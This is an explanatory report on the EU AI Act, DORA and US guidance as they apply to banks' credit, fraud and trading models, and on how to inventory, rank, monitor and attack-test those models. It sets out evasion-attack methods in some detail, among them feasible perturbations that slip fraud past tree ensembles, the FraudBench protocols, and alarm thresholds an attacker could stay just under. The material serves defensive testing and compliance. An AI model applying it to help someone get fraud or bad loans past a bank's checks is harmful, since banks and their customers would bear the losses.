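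Retraining makes it hard to tell whether an older model is still exempt from the 2024 Act. The Act's recitals treat a significant change as equivalent to a "substantial modification", which is broadly a change that the provider did not plan for when it first checked the system against the Act. Older models never had that check. A lender that refits the same model each quarter on fresh data can argue that its design is unchanged, but this would be harder to argue after adding a new data source. The exemption also discourages lenders from redesigning old models to resist attacks, because the redesign could bring a model under the Act.

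### What DORA adds

DORA (Regulation 2022/2554) has applied since 17 January 2025. It covers banks, payment institutions, investment firms, insurers and most other regulated financial firms, but not every non-bank lender. It applies to fraud, credit and trading models because they are part of a firm's information and communication technology (ICT). *Comments EU-Cyber Resilience Act*, a lobbying submission in the German parliament's register, says that DORA covers such systems from development to decommissioning, and argues on that basis for relief from separate EU rules on the security of digital products.

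Article 10 of DORA requires firms to have ways to detect anomalous activity promptly, with alert thresholds that trigger a response. Firms must also monitor user activity and regularly test whether their detection works. Thousands of automated requests to a loan quotation tool would clearly fall under this duty. The fraud ring's 300 extra payments a day are a harder case, because nothing unusual happens to the bank's computers.

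The detailed rules on scanning are in a different Article 10, that of Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, which supplements DORA. The European Union's *Article 10 Vulnerability and patch management* (2024) requires automated vulnerability scans at least weekly on ICT assets that support a critical or important function, meaning one whose failure would materially impair the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. The firm sets the frequency for other assets according to their risk. At the illustrative bank, the fraud model supports card payments, which would almost certainly qualify as critical or important. Consumer lending would qualify if it made up a large share of the bank's business.

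Firms must also track the third-party software libraries that these functions depend on, check that ICT suppliers handle vulnerabilities in their services, and set deadlines for installing patches.

These rules define a vulnerability as any exploitable weakness in "an asset, system, process or control". That is broad enough to include a fraud model's tendency to give low scores to small payments at petrol stations. A scanner won't find this weakness, but once the bank has found it by other means, it must record it, prioritise it and verify the fix. The regulation does not require the kind of test that would reveal model weaknesses.

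Such a test fits more easily into DORA's yearly testing programme. Every firm except the smallest must carry out appropriate tests, at least once a year, on all systems that support critical or important functions. The testers must be independent, but they can be the firm's own staff. The law's examples include source code reviews, scenario-based tests and penetration tests. A bank could run a feasible evasion attack on its fraud model as a scenario-based test and count it towards the programme, but it could also use only conventional tests.

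Larger or riskier firms selected by their authorities must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally every three years. Testers study the criminals most likely to target the firm and then imitate them against live systems. The exercise could include an evasion attack if the study identified fraud rings as a likely threat, but DORA does not require one. If the illustrative bank retrained its fraud model monthly, it would go through 36 versions between tests.

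### One weakness found in two models

Suppose the illustrative bank operates in the EU, builds its own credit and fraud models, and launches new designs of both in January 2028. Both models treat a long-established email address as a sign of low risk. Criminals can buy old addresses, and the bank's testers find that using one gets 5% of the cases each model would otherwise catch past it. The credit model refuses 600 applications a day, so it could wrongly approve up to 30 of them. The fraud model would miss 40 of the 800 frauds it now catches each day, reducing its recall from 80% to 76%. At $300 a payment, the bank could lose $12,000 a day to these missed frauds.

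| Duty | Credit model | Fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | The bank must decide whether the model still resists evasion to an appropriate level | None |
| AI Act, Article 72 | The bank must include the finding in its monitoring and reassess compliance | None |
| AI Act, Article 20 | If the model no longer complies, the bank must correct, disable or withdraw it immediately | None |
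| DORA, recording and fixing | The bank must record the weakness, prioritise it and verify the fix | Same |
| DORA, weekly scan and yearly test | Required if lending is a critical or important function | Required, since card payments almost certainly are one |

If the bank launched the credit model before December 2027 and has not changed its design significantly, the credit and fraud models are treated the same, because only DORA applies to them. If the bank had bought the credit model, the vendor would have the duties under Articles 15, 72 and 20. A trading model with a comparable weakness would be treated like the fraud model, but the EU's algorithmic-trading rules would also apply.

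The Act treats credit and fraud models differently because it is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. An unfair refusal of credit harms the applicant, while a missed fraud usually costs the bank, which already wants to prevent it. This argument is weaker for false alarms, which can matter as much to a customer as being refused a loan. The illustrative bank's fraud model flags 1,200 genuine payments a day, and some of those customers will be unable to pay at a till or will lose access to their accounts.

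### How robust is robust enough

Article 15 does not define an "appropriate" level of robustness or cybersecurity. It requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, and it requires measures against the named attacks only "where appropriate". The Act does not specify which attacks a tester should try, how many attempts to make or what failure rate would be too high, so the bank in the example can't look up whether 5% is acceptable.

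The same credit model might approve 5% of refused applications when testers change only the email address, and 15% when they can also change the stated income and loan purpose. Any pass mark therefore has to specify which fields the attacker may change and how many attempts are allowed, as well as a percentage. Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings of this sort in the Act's provisions and offer their analysis to the people writing the standards and benchmarks. Under Article 15, the Commission is supposed to encourage such benchmarks, but it has no deadline.

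Harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, were meant to supply the missing detail. Once the EU publishes a reference to one in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a system meeting the standard also meets the matching legal requirement. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

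A quality management standard can help a vendor organise its testing and keep records, but it does not set a level of resistance to poisoning or evasion. It is also less useful to banks than to unregulated vendors, because banks can meet most of the quality management duty by following their governance rules. Banks must still take the standard into account.

Some vendors' products will also come under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. A high-risk system that meets those requirements counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the vendor's formal declaration covers them. The Act would not normally cover a model that a bank builds only for itself. The Commission also has to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and 26, in which it could explain what level of testing it expects.

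For now a lender has to set its own limit and be able to justify it. It might decide, for example, that a broker who can change three fields and make 50 attempts should be able to turn no more than 2% of refusals into approvals. It should record why it chose those numbers and repeat the test after each retraining, since supervisors may well ask about both.

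## Turning requirements into an inventory, owners and a schedule

A bank can't test or monitor an AI system it doesn't know it has, so the first job is to build an inventory with one record for each system. Each record needs enough detail to plan an attack test or an emergency shutdown.

### The inventory record

The American agencies' April guidance describes an inventory of models in development and in use, according to the consulting firm KPMG. An inventory for finding vulnerabilities also has to include fixed payment rules, purchased tools and language-model assistants, whether or not they meet the agencies' definition of a model. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, an article for internal auditors, warns of "orphan" systems, which fall outside model risk management and have no owner, supplier check or approval record anywhere else. For example, a bank might buy an assistant that sorts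 credit applications and record it as excluded from model risk management because it is generative AI, even though its output influences who gets a loan.

The illustrative bank's record for its fraud model might look like this:

| Field | Illustrative entry | Use in finding weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 31, trained on 2 November, with the file's fingerprint | Confirms that the tested model is the one in use |
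| Decision it drives | Allow, check or block each card payment | Gives the cost of a wrong answer |
| Data sources | Card processor's feed, customer histories, investigators' fraud labels | Lists the possible routes for poisoning |
| Software components | One modelling library and 40 other packages, with version numbers | Shows whether a newly announced flaw affects the system |
| Vendor | An outside firm supplies a device-risk score, partly from another firm's data | Identifies what the bank can't inspect itself |
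| Who can query it | Anyone with a card number, who sees only whether the payment goes through; 60 staff, who see scores | Limits what a realistic test attacker may know |
| Who can change it | Four engineers can release a version; 61 accounts can edit labels, including one contractor's | Shows which insiders could corrupt it |
| How to switch it off | The duty manager can change to fixed rules within 15 minutes; last rehearsed in September | Limits losses during an attack |

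The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The software that releases a new version should automatically add the version and fingerprint to the record, because with monthly retraining, a spreadsheet that someone updates by hand will soon be out of date.

Supplier entries often need to include a vendor's own suppliers as well as the vendor. The U.S. Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024) draws on 42 interviews, in which many institutions said some of their AI capabilities came from their vendors' vendors.

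The last field, for fallback procedures, may be the one most often left blank. The European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) summarises what 13 banks said about their credit and fraud models. The banks had built AI inventories, but few had explicit fallback procedures for AI failures. None let a model keep learning after deployment, so their models changed only when someone released a new version. The sample is small, and the banks were reporting on their own practices.

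Each record also needs an owner, a date and a list of events that would make it outdated. Regulatory Council gives the example of an approval that predates a vendor's model update and so is not evidence of current oversight.

### Ranking the systems

No bank can test every system equally thoroughly, so it has to rank them. The Federal Reserve bases a model's materiality on its exposure and purpose, which is a reasonable start but ignores attackers. The ranking should use the possible loss, how much access an attacker would have, how quickly harm could occur and how long the correct labels take to arrive.

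The illustrative bank has a third system, a trading model that buys and sells currencies with the bank's own money and stops automatically once it has lost $250,000 in a day. Suppose a dishonest broker can get five bad loans a day past the credit model, at a loss of $8,000 each, and another trader can push the trading model to its daily loss limit. The table below compares these attacks with the fraud ring's 300 extra payments a day, at $300 each.

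| Illustrative bank | Fraud model | Credit model | Trading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Anyone with a stolen card; sees only whether the payment went through | Applicants and brokers; see decisions and interest rates | Any market participant; sees prices and orders |
| Loss per day of attack | $90,000 | $40,000 | $250,000 |
| Days before the bank notices | 10 | 120 | 1 |
| Loss per attack | $900,000 | $4.8 million | $250,000 |
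| Assumed attacks per year | 6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected loss per year | $5.4 million | $2.4 million | $250,000 |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The bank formally judges a loan after twelve months, but borrowers who never meant to repay miss instalments much earlier, so the table uses 120 days as the time it takes someone to spot the pattern. The trading figure applies only if staff find the cause before restarting the model. If they just restart it each morning, five days of the same attack cost $1.25 million.

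Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, likewise multiply the probability of an attack by its cost. They note that a lender can often recover something from an honest borrower who defaults, while an attacker may have moved the money out of reach. A bank that used its average loss on ordinary defaults to estimate that cost would therefore rank its credit model too low.

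The ranking depends on the attack frequencies, which are guesses. The credit model would move into first place if a broker managed such an attack slightly more than once a year. The ranking also counts only the bank's dollar losses, and harm to customers who are wrongly refused a loan or locked out of an account can be a good reason to move a system up.

The Federal Reserve also recommends assessing risk across models that share data or assumptions. The illustrative bank's fraud and credit models both treat old email addresses as a sign of lower risk, so an attacker with a single supply of them could defeat both. The bank should rank that shared input as a separate item, using the combined loss from the two models.

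### What is known about real attacks

Better frequencies are hard to find because there are very few public records of attacks on deployed financial models. One of the few criminal cases with a reported loss is in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI run by the non-profit MITRE (2023). An attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system led to losses of more than $77 million. According to Prompt Risk DB, a website that republishes ATLAS records, the attackers used a virtual camera app to show generated video to the face check, passed as their victims and sent invoices to supposed clients. Because the target was a tax office's identity check, the case gives little indication of how often anyone attacks a bank's credit or trading model.

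ATLAS also includes demonstrations by researchers. In one, according to Prompt Risk DB, researchers used a live deepfake to pass a mobile identity check under a victim's name, which could have caused financial harm but did not. The training company EC-Council counts 57 case studies in ATLAS and calls them real-world, but because some are demonstrations, a risk manager who treated them all as crimes would overestimate the threat.

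Raff and colleagues searched ATLAS and well-known research papers for malicious attacks outside academia. They excluded cases that had no other detailed account or that people had carried out entirely by hand. Eight examples remained, but these often did not meet the criteria either, for instance because the attackers were researchers who reported the flaw to the company. Raff and colleagues found no poisoning by an outsider without inside knowledge of the model. That result depends partly on the definition of poisoning, since NIST includes the mass mailings against Gmail's spam filter.

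Most financial institutions told the U.S. Treasury in late 2023 that successful attacks had mainly been social engineering (tricking people) and identity spoofing. In *Why do so?*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues questioned 139 industry practitioners and found some evidence that people had circumvented AI systems in practice. Criminals may also prefer to attack the computers around a model. In *MITRE ATLAS*, Liaghati (2025) included attacks on the systems that host AI among her examples of recent malicious activity.

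Researchers have recorded many more attacks in the laboratory. Zeng and colleagues sort published attacks relevant to financial AI into seventeen types, from flipped training labels to manipulated company accounts. These studies show which attacks can work under the researchers' assumptions. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers can't directly reproduce work on proprietary financial data, and that many defences have been tested only on simplified benchmarks.

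Vendors describe a more urgent threat. Sardine, which sells fraud detection, claims that automated attackers now adjust to a refusal in milliseconds, whereas human attackers needed hours or days. The security testing company NCC Group says it commonly finds instructions hidden in whitespace and images during its reviews. Both companies see more attacks than most academics do, but both sell protection against them. A bank could use these claims as ideas for tests, but should not use them to estimate how often attacks happen.

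None of these sources documents criminals poisoning or copying a bank's deployed credit, fraud or trading model. This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. When a thief gets past a fraud model, the bank records a fraud loss, usually without finding out whether the thief had studied the model. The Treasury also found that financial firms share little fraud data with each other, so a method that works at five banks may look like an isolated loss at each one.

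Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not yet pay for models trained to resist attack, which cost more and are usually less accurate. They make exceptions where attacks are likely or unusually expensive, and name public-facing fraud models as likelier targets. Their argument is a good reason to try cheaper controls first, but they still recommend testing.

They also propose checking a random sample of predictions thoroughly, to set an upper limit on how many could be attacks. This is hard to do for fraud because missed frauds are rare. If the illustrative bank phoned the cardholders behind 10,000 payments that its model had let through, it would expect to find about two missed frauds on a normal day and five while the ring was active. But a normal day's sample would contain five or more about one time in twenty, by chance. A sample of the 1,400 loans approved each day would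 be more informative, because a few bad loans make up a much larger share of them.

### From a legal phrase to an alarm

With the systems ranked, the bank can turn each legal requirement into work that someone can do and check. Suppose it operates in the United States, the European Union and Singapore. This table translates four of its requirements, and the numbers are illustrative:

| Requirement | Control | Measure | Alarm level | Owner | Stored evidence |
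|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model guidance: check that the model still performs as expected | Calculate the fraud model's results once payments are ten days old | Recall, by day and by week | Below 76% for a day or 78.5% for a week | Head of card fraud | Daily figures, model version, response to each alarm |
| EU AI Act: where appropriate, guard against inputs designed to cause a mistake | Attack the credit model before each release | Share of refusals that a simulated broker turns into approvals by changing three fields in up to 50 attempts | Above 2% | Head of consumer lending | Test code and applications, results, release decision |
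| DORA: detect anomalous activity promptly | Count requests to the loan quotation tool | Quotes per account per hour | Above 60 | Head of security operations | Request logs, alerts, reasons for closing them |
| Singapore's AI guidelines: remain accountable for AI that others supply | Send the same 1,000 test records to the vendor's device-risk score each day | Number of scores that change | Any change without notice from the vendor | Manager of the vendor contract | Daily scores, vendor notices |

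The bank can set the recall alarm by calculating how much recall would vary by chance. The fraud model normally catches 80% of 1,000 frauds a day. If it catches or misses each fraud independently, the standard deviation of daily recall is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. An alarm set three standard deviations below normal would therefore trigger at about 76%. Over a week of 7,000 frauds, the standard deviation falls to about 0.5 points, so the weekly alarm can be set at 78.5%. The ring that reduces recall to 62% would trigger both alarms, while a smaller ring that reduced it to 78% would probably trigger only the weekly one. Real frauds come in batches on the same stolen cards, which makes recall vary more than this, so the bank should check the alarm levels against its own past weeks.

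The limit is 60 quotes an hour, twice the 30 that the busiest honest broker requests. An attacker who knew the limit could stay just below it and still collect more than 1,400 quotes in a day. The bank also needs a daily limit, and should look for several accounts that submit nearly identical applicant details.

The vendor test works only if the score depends on the record alone. Some device-risk services update their own lists of suspicious devices, which would change a few scores every day. In that case the bank should ask the vendor for a fixed test mode, or set the alarm threshold above the usual number of daily changes.

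Each alarm also needs an action, agreed in advance. For example, a result above 2% could block the release of a credit model, and only the head of risk could override the block. No regulator has approved any of these numbers, so the bank should record why it chose them and keep that record with the evidence. Regulatory Council suggests that auditors question any threshold that has never been breached or reviewed. The bank can test an alarm by setting it off deliberately, for example by sending 61 quotation requests in an hour from a test account.

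### The calendar

How often a check should run depends on how fast losses build up and how soon the data arrive. In the worst case, an attack costs the daily loss multiplied by the sum of the data delay and the interval between checks. With a monthly check of the fraud model's recall, this is the $3.6 million calculated earlier. A daily check reduces it to $90,000 × (10 + 1), or $990,000. An hourly check reduces it only to about $904,000, because fraud reports still take ten days to arrive. Money for faster checks is better spent on measures that don't need labels.

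| When | Illustrative checks | Reason for the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Trading losses and order counts; requests to the quotation tool; sudden changes in fraud alerts | Data arrive immediately, and the trading model could lose its daily limit within an hour |
| Daily | Recall on payments that have just turned ten days old; spread of inputs and scores; vendor test records | Each day of delay costs up to $90,000, and one day of payments is enough for stable figures |
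| Weekly | Software vulnerability scans; edits to fraud labels; approvals and missed instalments by broker | DORA requires weekly scans for critical functions, and a broker who sends ten applications a day gives too little data in one day |
| Quarterly | Full attack tests on all three models; review of who can query and change them; rehearsal of the off switch | A full test takes several people a week or two, and new attack methods appear between tests |
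| After an event | Short attack test after retraining, a new data source or a vendor update; a wider review after an unexplained loss or a newly published attack | The earlier test no longer describes the system in use |

The fraud model gets a new version every month, so a quarterly test alone would leave two out of three versions untested. The bank therefore also runs a short, event-driven test before each release. This test repeats attacks the bank already knows about and can run automatically. In the full quarterly test, people look for attacks that nobody at the bank has tried.

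A smaller lender with one slowly changing credit model could reasonably drop most of the daily work. It should keep the event-driven tests, because a new model version or data source can introduce a weakness at a bank of any size. New York's yearly penetration test and DORA's yearly testing are additional to this calendar, though a full attack test can count towards DORA's programme.

### Who does the work

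Banks usually divide responsibility into three "lines of defence". The business and technical staff who run a system are the first, the risk staff who challenge them are the second, and internal auditors are the third. Model owners belong to the first line and validators to the second. Security staff may be in either line or split between the two.

This arrangement can fail even when everyone does the assigned work. For example, suppose the fraud model tends to miss small fraudulent payments at petrol stations. Security staff find every patch in place, validators find recall at the usual 80%, and auditors confirm that both teams filed their reports. Nobody has tested the model with a string of such payments, because security staff leave the model's scores to the validators, who assume that the security team handles thieves' attempts to evade it.

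No survey measures exactly how common this is, but several sources suggest it is normal. The Global Risk Institute's *Adversarial Machine Learning* reports that 25 of 28 organisations in an older Microsoft survey had no protection against attacks on their machine-learning systems. One bank replied that it wanted to protect the client information in its models but had no plan. Raff and colleagues report that only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to building attack-resistant models. By late 2023, only a few of the institutions the Treasury interviewed had begun to examine attacks specific to AI.

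Machado (2026), a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, criticises "fragmented ownership" across IT, data science, business and control teams in the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not*. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), also European supervisors, write in *AI's impact on banking* that oversight by the second and third lines may need further development, though they warn against generalising from their sample of 13 banks.

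The remedy is to put one person's name beside the attack test in each inventory record. This should usually be the model owner, who has the budget and can get a weakness fixed. The rest of the work could be divided as follows:

- **Security staff** run the test together with a data scientist and someone who knows the crime. For a fraud model this would be an investigator, who can say what thieves actually try.
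- **Validators** approve the list of attacks beforehand and review the results. A model owner whose bonus depends on loan volume shouldn't be the only person to decide which attacks count or whether a failure is acceptable.
- **Auditors** pick a system and follow its trail from the legal requirement to the control, the alarm and the response. They should also look for systems that are missing from the inventory.

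The Federal Reserve uses the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by objective experts, from development through ongoing monitoring. Validators who see only a finished accuracy report can't analyze how a model could be attacked. A small bank without experts who can do this can hire outside testers, but one of its own managers still has to decide what happens when a model fails a test. Someone on duty at night also needs the authority to switch the model off without waiting for its owner.

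### Choosing among ATLAS, NIST and the Treasury framework

Three sets of public material can help at different stages of this work. ATLAS is best for deciding what to test. EC-Council counts 16 tactics (an attacker's aims, such as gaining access) in ATLAS, along with 170 techniques for achieving them and 35 countermeasures. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now updates the catalogue every month and lets users filter techniques by maturity. A bank can start with the mature techniques and use the monthly releases to trigger event-driven tests.

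Citigroup, JPMorganChase and Lloyds contributed to the latest phase, but much of the new material concerns language models and agents, so less of it applies to testing a card fraud model. MITRE's separate Fight Fraud Framework, a catalogue of fraudsters' tactics and techniques, may be a better source of realistic attacks for that model.

NIST's attack vocabulary is more useful for checking a test plan for gaps. For each system, a bank can go through evasion, poisoning, extraction and privacy attacks and record why it has left any out. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is broader, grouping work under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Its security section, which myctrl.tools reproduces, lists deceptive inputs, data poisoning and the theft of models or data as common concerns, but a bank needs much more detail to write a test. *SAFE-AI Full Report* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues,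 2025) helps by linking NIST's security controls to the threats in ATLAS. Watson (2026), in *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment*, reports that NIST is developing a version of the framework for critical infrastructure and took comments until 6 October on a draft framework for testing AI.

The Treasury's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework comes closest to a ready-made list of controls and evidence. More than 100 financial institutions helped develop the framework, which was released on 19 February, according to the law firm Lowenstein (2026). The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* describes it as an adaptation of NIST's framework for institutions of any size. It contains 230 control objectives. According to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), a firm first answers a questionnaire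 about its use of AI, and the result determines how many objectives apply, from 21 for a beginner to all 230. The illustrative bank would probably need to meet all 230, because its own models make autonomous decisions with sensitive data. For each objective, the framework offers five sample controls and four examples of evidence, which can save a compliance team weeks of drafting.

The framework leaves the harder choices to the bank. KPMG, whose staff contributed to it, describes it as neither an exhaustive catalogue of risks and controls nor a source of instructions for particular roles, so it doesn't specify who should attack the fraud model. One objective is to monitor the AI risks of third-party resources, including contract compliance, as summarised by Illinois Lawyer Now (2026). A bank could claim to meet that objective by reading the vendor's contract once a year or by sending the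 vendor 1,000 test records every day. The framework also lists as a reference SR 11-7, a letter the agencies replaced two months after the framework came out.

Use of the framework is voluntary, but Lowenstein expects state regulators to look to it for emerging best practice. A bank starting from nothing should fill in its inventory first, then choose about ten attacks from ATLAS and the fraud catalogue and run them against its highest-ranked system. It can then go through the Treasury's 230 objectives to find what it has missed. If it starts with the objectives, it could spend a year on documents before it tests a model.

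## Repeated attack testing of credit and fraud models

The illustrative bank runs attack tests every quarter and before each release. Testers take records that the model handled correctly, such as frauds it flagged, alter them as a criminal might, and count how many the model then gets wrong. A search program proposes the alterations because there are too many combinations to try by hand. Most of these programs come from research on images, and on financial records they can make a model look much weaker or much safer than it is.

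### Why methods built for images mislead

An attack on an image classifier usually changes many pixels slightly, and researchers limit how far each pixel can move so that the picture still looks the same to a person. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on attacks against models that read tables of data and explains why such a limit is not enough for them. Some fields, such as a date of birth, can't change at all. Others accept only certain values, such as Visa or Mastercard for a card's network.

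Some fields also depend on others. A 36-month loan of $10,000 at 12% a year has a monthly instalment of $332. If a search program lowers the amount to $9,000 without also lowering the instalment to $299, the record is invalid, and the lender's software might well reject the application before the model scores it.

Changing a single field in an applicant's record, such as from "employed" to "unemployed", can describe a different risk. A test attack should change the record in a way that misleads the model about the risk, as overstating income does. Paying off a credit card before applying also changes the record, but it makes the applicant a safer borrower, so the risk score should fall.

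Some changes to an applicant's data are harder to make than others. An applicant can easily type a higher income if nobody asks for a payslip, but lowering a card balance takes money. Limiting the size of each change doesn't account for this difference. Only five of the 53 papers concentrated on finance, so a bank will have to write much of its own test.

### The cheapest change that crosses the threshold

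The test can be written as an optimisation problem. Call the original record *x*, the altered record *x′*, the model's risk score *s* and the decision threshold *t*. The task is to find the *x′* with the lowest cost *c*(*x*, *x′*) that meets three conditions:

- *s*(*x′*) < *t*, so the payment goes through or the lender approves the loan.
- *x′* is valid, which means it obeys every rule about permitted values and about how fields depend on each other.
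- Every field outside the attacker's control has the same value in *x′* as in *x*.

Ideally, testers measure the attacker's cost in dollars. Suppose the cheapest valid change that gets a $300 fraud past the illustrative bank's model costs the thief $20 for one payment and $400 for another. The thief would lose money by making the second change, however small it looks in the data.

In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) fix a budget for changing a record and search for a valid change within it that makes the model give the wrong answer. The feasible success rate is the share of test records for which the search finds such a change. A tester who knows the smallest budget that allows such a change for each record can calculate this rate for any budget.

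Published tests seldom measure an attack's cost in money. CaFA limits each numerical change to one-thirtieth of the field's range and then tries to alter as few fields as possible. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) limit each change to a tenth of a standard deviation, which they describe as a stress test, not a model of what attacks cost. A bank that borrows either limit should check what it amounts to in each field, since a tenth of a standard deviation in income may be several thousand dollars.

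A search can miss changes that would fool the model within the given budget and rules, so the measured attack success rate is a minimum, and a better search could raise it.

### Running the test

The tester first decides what the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attack program can read the whole model, while in a black-box test it can only submit records and see the model's outputs. Some black-box attacks need the model's score, while others need only its decision. A card thief never sees the model, so a white-box test exaggerates what a thief could do. It is still worth running because it finds weaknesses quickly and because an employee might help the thief. The bank can then repeat the test using only the information an outsider would have to judge how urgent each weakness is.

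The bank should next define the validity rules, starting with the checks already built into its application form and payment software, then asking staff who know the data to add the rest. CaFA can also extract rules automatically from past records by looking for combinations of values that almost never occur together. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried this on data about which bank customers bought a product. They measured how many genuine records each set of rules accepted and how many deliberately broken records it rejected.

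One older method produced 51,000 rules that accepted 99.1% of the genuine records but caught only 7.9% of the broken ones. A better set of 5,000 rules accepted 88.3% and caught 75.1%. As the rules improved, the attack's feasible success rate fell from about 78% to about 30%. The rate fell because the better rules excluded attacks that would have been impossible in practice, not because the model had become safer.

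Rules can also be too strict. The better set wrongly rejected about one genuine record in eight, so it probably also rejected some attacks that would have worked. Ben-Tov and colleagues checked realism more directly by trying to build working web pages from altered records of 11 real phishing pages. They succeeded for up to about 55% of the pages, and using the extracted rules worked no better than changing as few fields as possible. A bank can do a similar check by asking a fraud investigator which of 20 successful test attacks a thief could carry out.

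The tester then picks several attacks that search in different ways, because each misses some weaknesses. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), an earlier benchmark of neural networks, combines an attack that follows the model's gradient with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most promising altered records.

Repeated tests also need a fixed rule for counting successful attacks. TabularBench attacks only records that the model classified correctly and that an attacker would want to disguise, and it counts an invalid result as a failed attack. Suppose the illustrative bank attacks 1,000 flagged frauds. The search gets 400 of them below the threshold, but 320 of the altered records are invalid. The feasible success rate is therefore 8%, and reporting 40% by including the invalid records would cause needless alarm.

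To compare the result with the last run, the bank has to use the same records, rules, attack code and budget on both versions of the model. Otherwise a higher attack success rate may only mean that the testers have improved. The bank should also run a second test with recent frauds and new attacks, because a model can gradually get good at passing a test that never changes.

### Models built from decision trees

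The illustrative bank's fraud model, like many in production, consists of several hundred decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the amount is below $250, that leads to a number. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes how gradient boosting, the most common way of building such models for fraud, adds up these numbers and uses a function to convert the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. XGBoost is a widely used program for building these models.

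The resulting score changes in steps. Raising a payment from $200 to $240 may leave it unchanged, while raising it from $249 to $250 may change it a lot. Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, which is the slope of the score as each field changes. Between jumps the slope is zero, so an attacker can't use it to choose which way to change a field.

Some black-box attacks estimate the slope of a model's score by making tiny changes to the input and watching the score. These attacks will run on a tree model, but they can make it look much more robust than it is. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) attacked an XGBoost model that detects phishing links and averaged its accuracy over a range of attack sizes. Under ZOO, which estimates slopes, the average was 0.98, almost the same as without any attack, and giving ZOO more queries made no difference. Under Square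 Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, the average was 0.36. A vendor could truthfully report the 0.98, so a buyer should ask which attack produced it.

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) showed that testers can also compute the exact smallest change that alters a tree model's answer. In general this problem is NP-complete, as *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) notes, so the exact calculation can take far too long on a large model. Faster methods find a change that works but is not necessarily the smallest. In one comparison in the 2020 paper, three of them found changes between 4 and 14 times larger than the minimum. A tester who relied on the worst of these would greatly overestimate how much an attacker had to alter a record.

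A good compromise is a search that uses the thresholds inside the trees. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) used one on models that detect network intrusions. For each field, the program finds the thresholds within the attacker's reach, tries values just above and below them, and keeps the value that gives the lowest score. When the attacker could roughly double a typical field, the XGBoost model still caught 99.7% of the attacks, and an exact solver confirmed that the tree models were this hard to evade.

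This result may not contradict the 0.36 from Rajhans and Khawarev, because the data were different and Zaro let the attacker alter only 42 of the 82 fields, while Rajhans and Khawarev let the attacker alter every field. We can't judge whether XGBoost is robust without specifying which fields the attacker controls.

### How the protocol changes which model looks safest

FraudBench, published in August 2026, tests this dependence. It runs matched attacks under protocols with different rules for validity and the attacker's control. It uses four public datasets: two of card and online payment fraud, one of simulated card fraud (Sparkov), and one of loans from the American platform Lending Club.

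The simplest protocol runs an unrestricted attack without checking whether the resulting records are valid. Another runs the same attack and discards the invalid records afterwards. A third repairs the record after every step of the search, for example by recalculating the instalment from the loan amount, interest rate and term. The strictest also freezes the fields that the attacker can't change. The table shows how many valid records fooled a neural network under each protocol, averaged over three runs. IEEE-CIS is the online payments dataset.

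| Protocol | Lending Club | IEEE-CIS | Sparkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard invalid records afterwards | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair the record after each step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Repair, and freeze fields outside the attacker's control | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

The unrestricted search broke the instalment formula almost every time it was run on the Lending Club test set of about 26,800 loans. A lender that discarded the invalid records afterwards would find only three or four successful attacks and wrongly conclude that its model was nearly immune. The low count only shows that the search was bad at producing valid loans, which borrowers do without trying when they fill in an application.

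Freezing fields raised the Lending Club count because, without the freeze, about a quarter of the altered records broke some other rule. The search changed about the same number of decisions either way. On IEEE-CIS, the freeze cut the count from 93.7 to 4.3 because that model relies heavily on fields a thief can't change. This suggests that giving more weight to information the attacker doesn't supply is a useful defence.

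The choice of protocol also changes which model looks safest. FraudBench used Square Attack to compare the neural network with XGBoost and an ensemble that averages the predictions of those two and a simpler model. The figures below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which measure how well a model ranks bad cases above good ones. Random ranking would score about 0.035 on IEEE-CIS and 0.20 on Lending Club.

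| Model | IEEE-CIS, validity ignored | IEEE-CIS, invalid discarded | Lending Club, validity ignored | Lending Club, invalid discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.109 | 0.432 | 0.121 | 0.305 |
| XGBoost | 0.037 | 0.548 | 0.179 | 0.360 |
| Ensemble | 0.063 | 0.516 | 0.139 | 0.367 |

On IEEE-CIS, discarding invalid records reverses the ranking of the three models, moving the neural network from best to worst. On Lending Club, the ensemble replaces XGBoost in first place, though by a small margin.

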